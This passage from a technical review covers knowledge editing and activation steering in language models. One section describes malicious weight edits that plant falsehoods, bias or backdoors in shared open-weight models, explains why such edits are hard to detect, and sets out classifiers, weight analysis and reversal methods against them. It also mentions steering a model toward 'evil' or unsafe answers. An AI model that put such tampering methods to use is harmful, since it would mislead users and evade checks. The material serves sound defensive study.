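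SCR also did better when each update described an event instead of a single fact. For the editing methods, GPT-4o first broke each event into triples. After a series of these updates to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 14.2 percent on questions about the events and SCR scored 53.0 percent. On unrelated questions, the unedited model scored 56.7 percent, compared with 20.0 percent after AlphaEdit and 50.9 percent with SCR. The loss with AlphaEdit is clearer here than on ZsRE because the unedited model's score was much higher. Breaking up the events may have put the editing methods at a disadvantage, though, since SCR could use the original text.

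Retrieval makes each query slower. With 1,000 stored facts, a query took 1.75 seconds with SCR and 0.83 seconds with AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds for each edit, whereas adding a fact to SCR took almost no time. At these rates, AlphaEdit saves computing time overall once users have asked about 15 questions for every edit. A popular service would pass that point quickly, so developers have reason to consider the extra time retrieval takes.

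The number of stored facts had little effect on SCR's speed or memory use, but it affected accuracy. When SCR retrieved three facts per question, reliability fell from 95 percent with 100 stored facts to 86 percent with 1,000. A much larger collection could make the right fact harder to find, as happened with MeLLo's longer lists of edits.

A developer might hope to get the benefits of both approaches by editing the weights and also retrieving facts. Ren and colleagues tried this after applying the full series of edits:

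| Method | Reliability (%) | Portability (%) | Average of four measures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR with the unedited model | 84.4 | 46.4 | 55.7 |
| SCR after AlphaEdit | 81.9 | 26.8 | 48.6 |
| SCR after WISE | 66.3 | 27.9 | 41.3 |
| SCR after ROME or MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Retrieval improved some of the edited models' scores, but the unedited model did better with the same retrieved facts. The zeros come from models that no longer produce sensible text, which retrieval can't fix. With AlphaEdit, reliability hardly changed but portability fell by 20 points, which suggests that the edits made the model worse at using the text in its prompt.

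### Judging which documents to believe

When a retrieved document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model has to favour one or the other. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, asked whether 1,000 edits change how a model makes this choice for facts that nobody edited. This is a single-author preprint, so its findings need independent confirmation.

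The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 174 facts that the unedited model reliably knew. None had the same subject as an edited fact. Anand gave the model a passage about each fact and compared the probabilities of two answers. For a passage that contradicts the model, the measure is:

M = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

If the model gives the passage's answer a probability of 0.6 and its own answer a probability of 0.2, M is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive M means that the model gives the passage's answer the higher probability, and an M far from zero means that it gives one answer a much higher probability than the other.

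Some passages agreed with the model. Others contradicted it with a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a false claim backed by an authority that the passage gave no reason to trust. A model that can tell these situations apart should give very different values of M for different facts and passages. The standard deviation of M on plain false claims fell by 36 percent after editing with a cautiously tuned form of LoRA and by 38 percent after editing with MEMIT. Random changes to the weights, matched in size to an edit, reduced it by only 2 percent.

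A smaller spread can be harmless. If editing halved every value, the model would still choose the same answers and be most confident about the same ones. Anand therefore also tested whether the model's most confident choices were right. Suppose a model gets one of four choices wrong. A system that leaves out the model's least confident choice would avoid the error if that choice is the wrong one, but not if the wrong choice is the most confident one. Accuracy across the four choices is 75 percent in both cases.

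The test for this ranks the choices by confidence and calculates the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on. In the example, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25 if the wrong choice comes last, averaging 0.06. If it comes first, they are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, averaging 0.52. This average approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Increase in the area |
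|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 0 |
| Random change, matched in size | 62.50 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 0.102 |

Anand also reports that the error rate on the quarter of choices in which the model was most confident rose from 0.217 to 0.342, while the overall error rate rose far less. A system that answered only when the model was confident would therefore make many more mistakes than the change in accuracy suggests.

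General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain this. Random changes that cut the MMLU score to 37.25 percent increased the area by 0.088, while MEMIT increased it more with only a small loss on MMLU. But the claim that LoRA caused no general damage is doubtful. The MMLU scores move in steps of 0.25 points, which suggests that the test had 400 questions, too few to detect a small loss reliably. LoRA also roughly tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. MEMIT raised perplexity only from 9.8 to 11.5, so its result is better evidence than LoRA's.

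It is also unclear whether the harm comes from inserting new facts or from training in general. Anand repeated 100 edits with a more aggressive form of LoRA but shuffled the answers, so that the model learned mismatched facts. The spread shrank about as much as before. Anand therefore treats the result for aggressive LoRA as a side effect of fine-tuning, and the result for the cautious version could have the same explanation. The cause matters for explaining the effect, but the edited model is harmed either way.

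Another difficulty is that all three kinds of contradicting passage give the same answer, so a model can recognize the good evidence only from its wording. The final test was more realistic because models wrote their own answers using documents from a search system. Accuracy fell from 59.2 percent before editing to 47.1 percent with cautious LoRA and 45.4 percent with MEMIT. Every search returned one correct document, one outdated one and one misleading one, so the losses would probably be smaller in everyday use.

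The effect also appeared in Mistral-7B, but its size varied more than threefold depending on the order of the edits. In Qwen, applying MEMIT's changes to any one of the five layers it edits had almost no effect on the spread, and removing the changes from any one layer undid only about half of the harm. A developer therefore couldn't repair the model by restoring a single layer.

### Remedies for lifelong editing

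Defenders of parameter editing can reply that ROME and MEMIT are old and that newer methods address the problem directly. AlphaEdit, the best-known example, kept 74 percent of its edits after 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1. The AlphaEdit paper reported nearly 99 percent after 2,000 edits to Llama 3, but on CounterFact's more lenient test.

AlphaEdit's protection is also unreliable. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, Anand found that the model scored 27.5 percent on MMLU, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Making the same edits in two other orders gave 24.5 and 51.75 percent. With batches of 200 edits instead of 100, the score was 57.5 percent. Anand estimated the layer's existing keys from fewer samples than usual, which may have made it harder for AlphaEdit to find spare directions. The usual measure of edit success stayed at 100 percent throughout, so a developer who checked only that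 would have missed the collapse.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, argue that the trouble comes from adding changes to a weight matrix. As the changes accumulate, the matrix grows, and so does its condition number, which is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one. A high condition number means that the matrix stretches some inputs far more than others. Their method, MOSE, multiplies the matrix W by an orthogonal matrix R instead. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, which means that RᵀR = I. The overall size of W then stays the same:

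‖RW‖² = tr(WᵀRᵀRW) = tr(WᵀW) = ‖W‖²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The singular values don't change either, so the condition number stays the same. To choose R, the researchers minimize:

λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ contains the keys to preserve, K₁ contains the keys for the new facts, and V₁ contains the intended values for those facts. As in MEMIT, a larger λ gives more weight to existing knowledge. This problem has an exact solution, so MOSE can compute R directly.

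The two-dimensional example used for ROME shows a limitation of editing by rotation. W was the identity matrix, the key was (1, 1), and the intended value was (1, 2). The current output has a length of about 1.41 and the intended one about 2.24, and a rotation cannot change length. If we ignore the keys to preserve, the best rotation gives about (0.63, 1.26), which has the right direction but is too short. It also moves the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) by about 0.32 each. ROME's change depends on how closely a key resembles the edited one, whereas a rotation acts on the layer's output whatever the key. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so R can leave most directions almost unchanged, but it still cannot change an output's length.

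Keeping the matrix numerically stable is not enough to preserve knowledge. To demonstrate stability, Xu and colleagues multiplied a weight matrix by a series of random orthogonal matrices, and its size and condition number stayed the same. But these multiplications would scramble the layer's output. The second ingredient, the term that protects existing keys, must therefore be responsible for much of the preservation.

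Xu and colleagues report that, across three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, MOSE improved sequential editing performance by 12.08 percent over current methods and kept 95.73 percent of the models' general abilities on four tasks. They evaluated edits on reliability, generality and locality, which don't show whether a model can reason with the new facts or still judges documents well. MOSE also chooses which layers to edit based on how strongly they respond to the new knowledge, so the improvement may not come from the rotation alone.

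Methods that store edits in a separate memory avoid much of the damage because they leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE, one such method, is safe largely because its edits apply to so few inputs. In tests by Ren and colleagues, it scored 60.3 percent on reliability but only 2.7 percent on reworded questions, about the same as the unedited model.

The way these methods were originally tested makes the defence harder to assess. Ren and colleagues reviewed the original tests of 14 editing methods, including AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE. Only CoRE and AnyEdit were tested with free generation, and only on single edits, so no test combined free generation with a long series of edits. Only AlphaEdit and EAMET were tested for portability.

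Developers may also be able to avoid sequential editing by keeping a copy of the original model and a list of every edit, then applying the whole list to a fresh copy at once whenever the list changes. Mistakes from earlier rounds would then not build up in the weights. Each update would take longer as the list grew, and MEMIT took more than seven hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J. Meng and colleagues' results for such large batches also come from the more lenient tests, so researchers would first need to check how many of the facts the model can state in its own words.

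## Malicious edits, and how edits are detected and undone

Someone who wants to mislead a model's users may need only a few edits, far fewer than the thousands that can ruin a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, rewrite a handful of facts and share the result, and the model's scores on general tests could stay almost the same.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* that researchers have largely overlooked the risk of malicious edits. In their main scenario, someone publishes a model and says that extra training on news articles has made it better at summarizing. The model may summarize better, but the publisher has also edited in falsehoods that favour a political view.

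### Cost, stealth and missing checks

Editing a model takes little data or time. Free software supports many methods, and most need only one example of each new fact. MEMIT takes almost three minutes to change ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Edits are also hard to notice, because methods such as ROME leave the model's size and speed unchanged. A user who spots a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

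Youssef and colleagues point out that, as of early 2025, platforms such as Hugging Face let people share modified models without anyone checking how the models were made. By then, other researchers had used editing to insert misinformation, bias and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and to weaken safety training.

The position paper also answers three objections, one of which is that editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker. Youssef and colleagues reply that improved methods avoid much of the damage. This is too optimistic for long series of edits, but an attacker may want to change only five facts.

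Another objection is that most people use proprietary models, whose developers control the weights. The reply is that journalists and organizations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that a journalist's readers may never learn that a model was involved.

The last objection is that unedited models already produce bias and falsehoods. Youssef and colleagues answer that an edit can be much more targeted, so tests that look for systematic patterns may miss it. This argument is convincing for a single false fact but less so for bias. In one experiment they cite, inserting one gender-biased sentence made Llama 3 more biased in most other categories, which a broad test might well detect.

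Training on synthetic documents can also implant a falsehood, and can do so more thoroughly than editing, though it takes more resources.

### How far malicious edits corrupt reasoning

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how malicious edits affect a model's reasoning. Its 6,863 cases cover false or outdated facts, biased statements and harmful responses. The table shows results for false facts inserted with ROME. The first two rows give the share of answers that agree with the false facts, before and after editing.

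| Measure | Llama 3 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one edited fact | 22.0 → 99.1 | 24.4 → 87.2 | 21.2 → 99.4 |
| Questions that take several steps | 15.6 → 21.0 | 21.5 → 24.3 | 16.7 → 18.3 |
| Unrelated answers that stayed the same | 41.7 | 50.3 | 41.5 |

The false facts were easy to insert but rarely carried over to longer questions, a problem that developers also face when they make honest updates. The scores don't show how many of the remaining answers were correct, because an edit can lead a model to an answer that is neither the original fact nor the inserted one. The scoring may also be lenient, since unedited models already scored more than 20 percent on the false facts.

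WISE spread false facts further, reaching 47.9 percent on the longer questions in Llama 3. The highest scores, about 70 percent for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, came from a method that supplies the false facts as text while the model runs. To use this method, an attacker would need to control what the model reads rather than alter its weights.

To measure how stealthy edits are, Mao and colleagues made five at a time and ran general tests on the edited models. After ROME inserted misinformation into Llama 3, the model's score fell from 62.2 to 61.1 percent on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 33.0 to 31.9 percent on a set of factual questions. They conclude that such edits are difficult to detect, but the last row of the table shows that ROME changed more than half of the unrelated answers in two of the models. Comparing an edited model directly with the original would reveal such changes,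 which general test scores can miss.

### Detecting edits from a model's answers

Much of the research on defences comes from the group behind the position paper. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), they trained a classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones, using the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. Edited models tend to be unusually confident about their new facts.

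The researchers measured performance with an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P (precision) is the share of flagged facts that are edited, and R (recall) is the share of edited facts that the classifier flags. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-J, with the classifier trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

| Editing method | ZsRE, both kinds of evidence | CounterFact, both kinds | ZsRE, probabilities only | CounterFact, probabilities only |
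|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 75.6 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 65.2 |
| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

Edits made by trained networks (MEND and MALMEN) are harder to detect. MALMEN raises the new answer's probability only slightly, while MEND makes the model more confident about unedited facts too.

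A user won't normally have a list of known edits to train on, but can make some by editing the original model. Classifiers trained this way also worked on versions of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL that other people had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They usually worked on a different dataset as well, except with MALMEN, where classifiers trained on ZsRE and tested on CounterFact scored only 25.9 in GPT-J and 6.8 in GPT-2 XL.

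The classifier has to be trained on edits made with the same method the attacker used, and Mao and colleagues report that such detectors don't generalize well to unfamiliar methods. The user must also know which facts to check. If the test contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the precision and recall behind the 98.0 score imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 1.4 percent of unedited facts. At that rate, someone who checked 10,000 facts, 10 of them edited, would find nearly all 10 edits but also get about 140 false alarms.

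*How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes a classifier that detects facts someone has slipped into the prompt, using only the ten most likely next tokens, which some proprietary services reveal. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that classifiers can distinguish five kinds of harmful edit from harmless factual updates.

### Traces in the weights

A user who has the weights can look for edits without guessing which facts to ask about. ROME's update is a rank-one matrix, so all its rows are multiples of one vector. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80 percent of these rows pointed the same way. Adding the update made the rows of the edited matrix much more alike, so it stood out from the matrices in other layers. In Llama 3, about half of the update's rows pointed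 each way, and the edited matrix did not stand out like this.

The inserted answer can also be recovered from the edited weights. Youssef and colleagues made hundreds of edits and trained the rest of the model to output the inserted answer when given only the edited matrix. For new ROME edits, the output was correct 99.4 percent of the time in GPT-2 XL, 96.5 percent in Llama 3 8B and 91.2 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. With AlphaEdit, accuracy was below 3 percent. They think this is because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less prominent.

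This method is meant for users who don't have the original model's weights, but the researchers made their training examples by editing the original model. Those users would have to make examples by editing the suspect model or a closely related one, which might work less well.

Someone who can examine the update itself may learn even more. According to *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), the mathematical pattern in an update can reveal what was edited. This helps investigators, but it could also expose private information that a developer edited the model to hide.

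### Reversing an edit

The simplest way to undo an edit is to restore the original weights. Youssef and colleagues tried to do without them. They used singular value decomposition to write the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one components, ordered by size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

If an edit is large, it should dominate the first few components, so removing those components should remove the edit. Suppose a diagonal matrix has the entries 1, 2 and 3, and an edit adds 10 to the first. Removing the largest component changes 11, 2 and 3 to 0, 2 and 3, which is close to the original. But if the edit had added only 0.5, the largest component would be the original 3, and removing it would damage the model and leave the edit in place.

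The researchers tested this on 310 single edits made with ROME. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Reversed, 1 component removed (%) | Reversed, 15 removed (%) | Still gives the inserted answer, 15 removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

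Removing the false answer was easier than restoring the original. Llama 3 scored about the same on six general tests before and after the reversal, so removing 15 components seems fairly safe.

Edits made with other methods were harder to reverse. Reversing MEMIT edits in Qwen2.5 worked 54.9 percent of the time at best. For AlphaEdit in Llama 3, the best rate was 64 percent, and reaching it required removing 2,162 components from each edited matrix, more than half of the total. The test of general abilities involved removing far fewer components, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep those abilities after losing this many.

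At least for ROME, these results contradict Mao and colleagues' claim that weight changes are difficult to revert without the original model. Their claim seems more justified for AlphaEdit.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for something that all edits have in common. They trained a single mask that switches off selected weights in the edited matrices. It reversed 80 percent of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and more than 70 percent of edits not used in training. When they applied the mask during editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent, so edits seem to depend on the weights it switches off.

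They conclude that edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. The result for new edits supports this, because a mask that only switches weights off could hardly supply old answers it was never trained on. Suppression could also explain why ROME and MEMIT edits often fail to reach related facts.

### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune models they download. If edits survive fine-tuning, a malicious edit could spread to every model built from the edited one, but if fine-tuning removes edits, developers would have to repeat useful corrections after each round of training.

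*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after training the models on unrelated commonsense questions.

| Editing method and model | Before (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
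| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, though by vastly different amounts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is especially vulnerable because it writes to directions that existing knowledge barely uses, so later training can change them freely. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that models lose edited facts more readily than facts they learned in ordinary training.

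Cheng and colleagues recommend removing unwanted edits by training only the edited layers. In their comparison on Llama 2, this reduced the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to 57.8 percent, compared with 90.55 percent after training every layer. But elsewhere they report the same 90.55 percent for GPT-2 XL after training with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and 56.9 percent for Llama 2. If 56.9 is the right figure for the comparison, training only the edited layers had no advantage.

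Fine-tuning is an unreliable way to undo edits. In one case, an edit changed a model's answer about where a man worked from Paris to Philadelphia. Fine-tuning erased the edit, but the model then answered "London" instead of Paris. Some malicious edits may also persist, as the position paper cites a study in which backdoors inserted by editing survived fine-tuning.

### What a user can check

A user who has the original weights can subtract them from the shared weights to see exactly what changed. Any difference is a warning if the publisher claims to have changed nothing. But differences are expected if the publisher claims to have fine-tuned the model, so a malicious edit could go unnoticed among them. A low-rank difference doesn't prove tampering, because LoRA fine-tuning also produces one.

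| What the user has | Possible check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Look for unusual confidence about suspect facts | Requires a list of facts and a classifier trained for the editing method |
| The shared weights | Remove the largest components and see how often the output changes | Requires knowing how much change is normal |
| The shared and original weights | Compare them directly | Honest fine-tuning also changes weights |

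For the check in the second row, Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components and had the models continue 100 unrelated passages. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage after a ROME edit, compared with 1.37 without one. The difference was smaller in Llama 3, which averaged 1.84 after an edit and 1.36 without one.

Users could avoid most of this work by downloading models directly from their developers. For modified models, the position paper proposes that someone verify whether the claimed training produces the published weights. It also suggests badges for publishers who disclose their edits, but a malicious publisher could leave some edits out.

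It also proposes building models that stop working properly if anyone edits them without a private key. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists making open-weight models resist tampering as an unsolved problem, and notes that existing defences train against only a narrow range of attacks.

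## Steering what a model says while it runs

A developer steers a model by adding a vector to its internal states while it runs. This doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to normal when the developer stops, whereas an edit to the weights lasts until someone removes it. The vector usually comes from the differences between two sets of examples, according to the review of methods in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). It tends to represent something general, such as politeness or honesty, rather than a single fact.

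### Adding a vector

Suppose that a company wants its customer service model to be more polite. The simplest common method, difference in means, has three steps:

1. Run the model on polite replies and on blunt ones, and save the residual stream at one layer.
2. Average each set and subtract: v = mean(polite) − mean(blunt).
3. While the model writes, add a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer, so that h becomes h + av.

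The number a sets the strength, and a negative value would make the model blunter.

Suppose a model's internal states have only two entries. Two polite replies give the states (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two blunt replies give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the blunt average from the polite one gives v = (2, 0). The model is completing "The parcel is", and its state is h = (1, 3). It picks the highest-scoring of three words. A word's score is the dot product of the state with the word's vector, which is (0, 2) for "late", (1, 1) for "unfortunately" and (2, −1) for "please".

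| Strength a | Steered state | "late" | "unfortunately" | "please" | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 6 | 4 | −1 | late |
| 0.5 | (2, 3) | 6 | 5 | 1 | late |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 6 | 8 | 7 | unfortunately |
| 4 | (9, 3) | 6 | 12 | 15 | please |

At a strength of 0.5, "unfortunately" gains a point but "late" still scores highest, so the customer sees no difference. At 2, the model can go on to write "The parcel is unfortunately late". At 4, it writes "The parcel is please", because "please" matches the polite direction best, even though it fits the sentence worst. The sentence's contribution to each score stays the same while v's contribution grows with a, so eventually v alone determines the outcome. In this example, only strengths between 1 and 2.5 are useful. Real models also rescale their states before each layer uses them, so a very large vector shrinks everything else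 in the state.

Researchers have to find the useful range of steering strengths by trial and error. They also have to choose a layer, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that steering vectors usually work best about halfway through the model. Combining vectors makes the search harder. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes choosing strengths for four vectors at once as a complex optimization problem.

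Steering is easier to adjust and undo than parameter editing. A developer can halve the strength for one customer and switch it off for another while using the same model. But the developer has to apply the vector on every run, which requires access to the model's internal states, so people using a proprietary model through an ordinary chat service can't steer it this way. (A developer who always adds the same vector to every token could save it in the model as a constant term, but that would be a parameter edit.) Simple steering is also much less selective than ROME, because a fixed vector shifts the model's state whatever the prompt is about.

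### Steering towards true answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes an early attempt to make models more truthful. The researchers used questions and answers labelled true or false to find attention heads and directions in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna models that were related to telling the truth. They then shifted the models' internal states in those directions while the models wrote their answers. This relies on the assumption that shifting a model's states in a direction that predicts true answers will lead the model to give true answers.

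Recent evidence suggests that steering can help when a model repeats popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to do this, a method from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scored higher than prompting in all three models tested. A model that repeats a misconception has probably also seen the correct answer in training, so steering might bring that answer out. But steering towards truthfulness can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as the name of Acme's new chief executive.

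The choice of which internal states to change also makes some difference. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.96 percent on commonsense and mathematics questions when its method chose which activations to steer in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 79.08 percent for activations chosen at random. A simpler method, which chooses activations by how much they differ between contrasting examples, reached 83.12 percent, so most of the gain over random choice didn't depend on the new method.

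A model might also invent fewer answers if it declined questions about subjects it lacks knowledge of. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity, such as a person or a place. Mechanisms identified in a base model also affect the chat model's behaviour, according to a summary by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026). The signal therefore influences what the model does as well as predicting it. This doesn't show that changing the signal reduces errors, because a model that declines more often may withhold right answers as well as wrong ones.

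*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and Anthropic's 2025 attribution-graph research as case studies that connect hallucinations to activity inside a model. Case studies can help explain particular errors, but they don't show how many errors a developer could prevent by steering.

### Hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues looked for individual neurons that are more active when a model hallucinates. They asked each of six models trivia questions ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they then measured:

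Share = ‖the neuron's own output‖ / ‖the whole MLP layer's output‖

They averaged this share over the tokens that contain the answer and trained a linear classifier to recognize hallucinations from these averages. A penalty during training reduced most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, which Gao and colleagues call H-neurons, made up at most 0.035 percent of the neurons in any model.

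The H-neuron classifiers were right about 70 to 84 percent of the time on new trivia questions, where guessing would score 50 percent. Classifiers that used the same number of random neurons scored 56 to 68 percent. The H-neuron classifiers usually did better on questions about invented things too, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. But on those questions, the one for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.1 percent, compared with 50.6 percent for random neurons, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that H-neurons did better in every model and setting.

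Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as a question about cats' feathers), believe misleading documents, give up correct answers when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. Smaller factors generally had the opposite effect, though some models did not change steadily. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

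This is evidence that changing the neurons can reduce some errors, such as answering a question that makes no sense. It doesn't show that suppressing them makes a model answer ordinary questions more accurately. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination effectively, because the model also has to remain helpful.

Cavus and colleagues repeated much of this work with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and the neurons again predicted errors. In Gemma, the probability that the classifier would rank a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer was 0.974 for biomedical questions, 0.811 for trivia and 0.628 for questions people had typed into a search engine. Chance would give 0.5.

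Suppressing the neurons did not make Gemma more accurate:

| Change to Gemma 3 4B | Trivia questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| H-neurons switched off | 47.2 |
| H-neurons doubled | 49.0 |
| Random neurons from the same layers (control) | 48.2 |

Cavus and colleagues take the fall from 49.6 to 47.2 percent as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role, since it is statistically significant and larger than the effect of random neurons. But the control score is also 1.4 points below normal, and a developer who wants fewer errors would want the score to rise. At least two possible explanations are more favorable to the original claim. The scoring rules count a refusal as a wrong answer, so the model may sometimes have admitted that it didn't know. The researchers also changed only nine neurons, whereas the proportion that Gao and colleagues report implies about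 35 in the same model.

The nine neurons are not unique either. Across the three sets of questions, the classifiers for Gemma selected 22 neurons, and 19 of these had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier left out. When two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the other more or less arbitrarily. The selection often changed when Cavus and colleagues retrained the classifiers on resampled data, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The neurons can still be useful for flagging doubtful answers, but a developer has little reason to think that hallucinations come from them.

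### Steering compared with prompting

Researchers also use steering to control style, behaviour and safety. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* describes vectors for traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy", which Anthropic tested on two small open models. Adding the "evil" vector led to unethical responses.

*EasyEdit2* (2025) presents free software that lets people steer models without writing the steering code themselves. One part calculates a vector from contrasting pairs of examples, and another applies it while the model runs. In one example, a few lines of code switch a model's output from English to Chinese. All the steering methods tested outperformed the baseline. Another demonstration uses a vector to move a model from safe to unsafe answers, and the researchers warn that the software needs safeguards against misuse.

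Steering should be compared with prompting as well as with doing nothing, since a developer could just ask the model to write in Chinese. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with Gemma 2 models of 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each model was steered towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers. The steered model had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept.

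Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent English (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

Score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

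Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. In the last column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts an instruction in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the internal states | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 0.676 | – |
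| LoRA | Trains small added matrices | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one average from another | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | Uses the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
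| Linear artificial tomography | Uses the main direction among differences between pairs of states | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Principal component analysis | Uses the direction in which the concept's states vary most | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction that a probe learned | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make example responses likely | 0.026 | 0.912 |

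Prompting scored highest overall, but its lead comes from the larger model. Prompting and LoReFT both averaged about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model, while on the 9-billion-parameter model prompting averaged 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. Wu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and on only 20 concepts, so its average isn't directly comparable with the others.

The methods rank very differently on detection and steering. Difference in means was the best detector and a linear probe came second, but both were poor at steering. Choosing sparse autoencoder features for how well they detect a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered the steering score. A direction that reliably shows when a model is writing about a bridge may be a poor way to make it write about one, much as the neurons that predict hallucinations did not prevent them.

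### Newer results

AxBench may have been unfair to sparse autoencoders, because it used automatically generated feature labels, some of which were poor. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features of Gemma 2 9B using the tags that people add to their Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, steering with sparse autoencoders came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but still did worse than prompting.

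The comparison with LoRA is not exact, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might also have scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is less useful in products than in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right.

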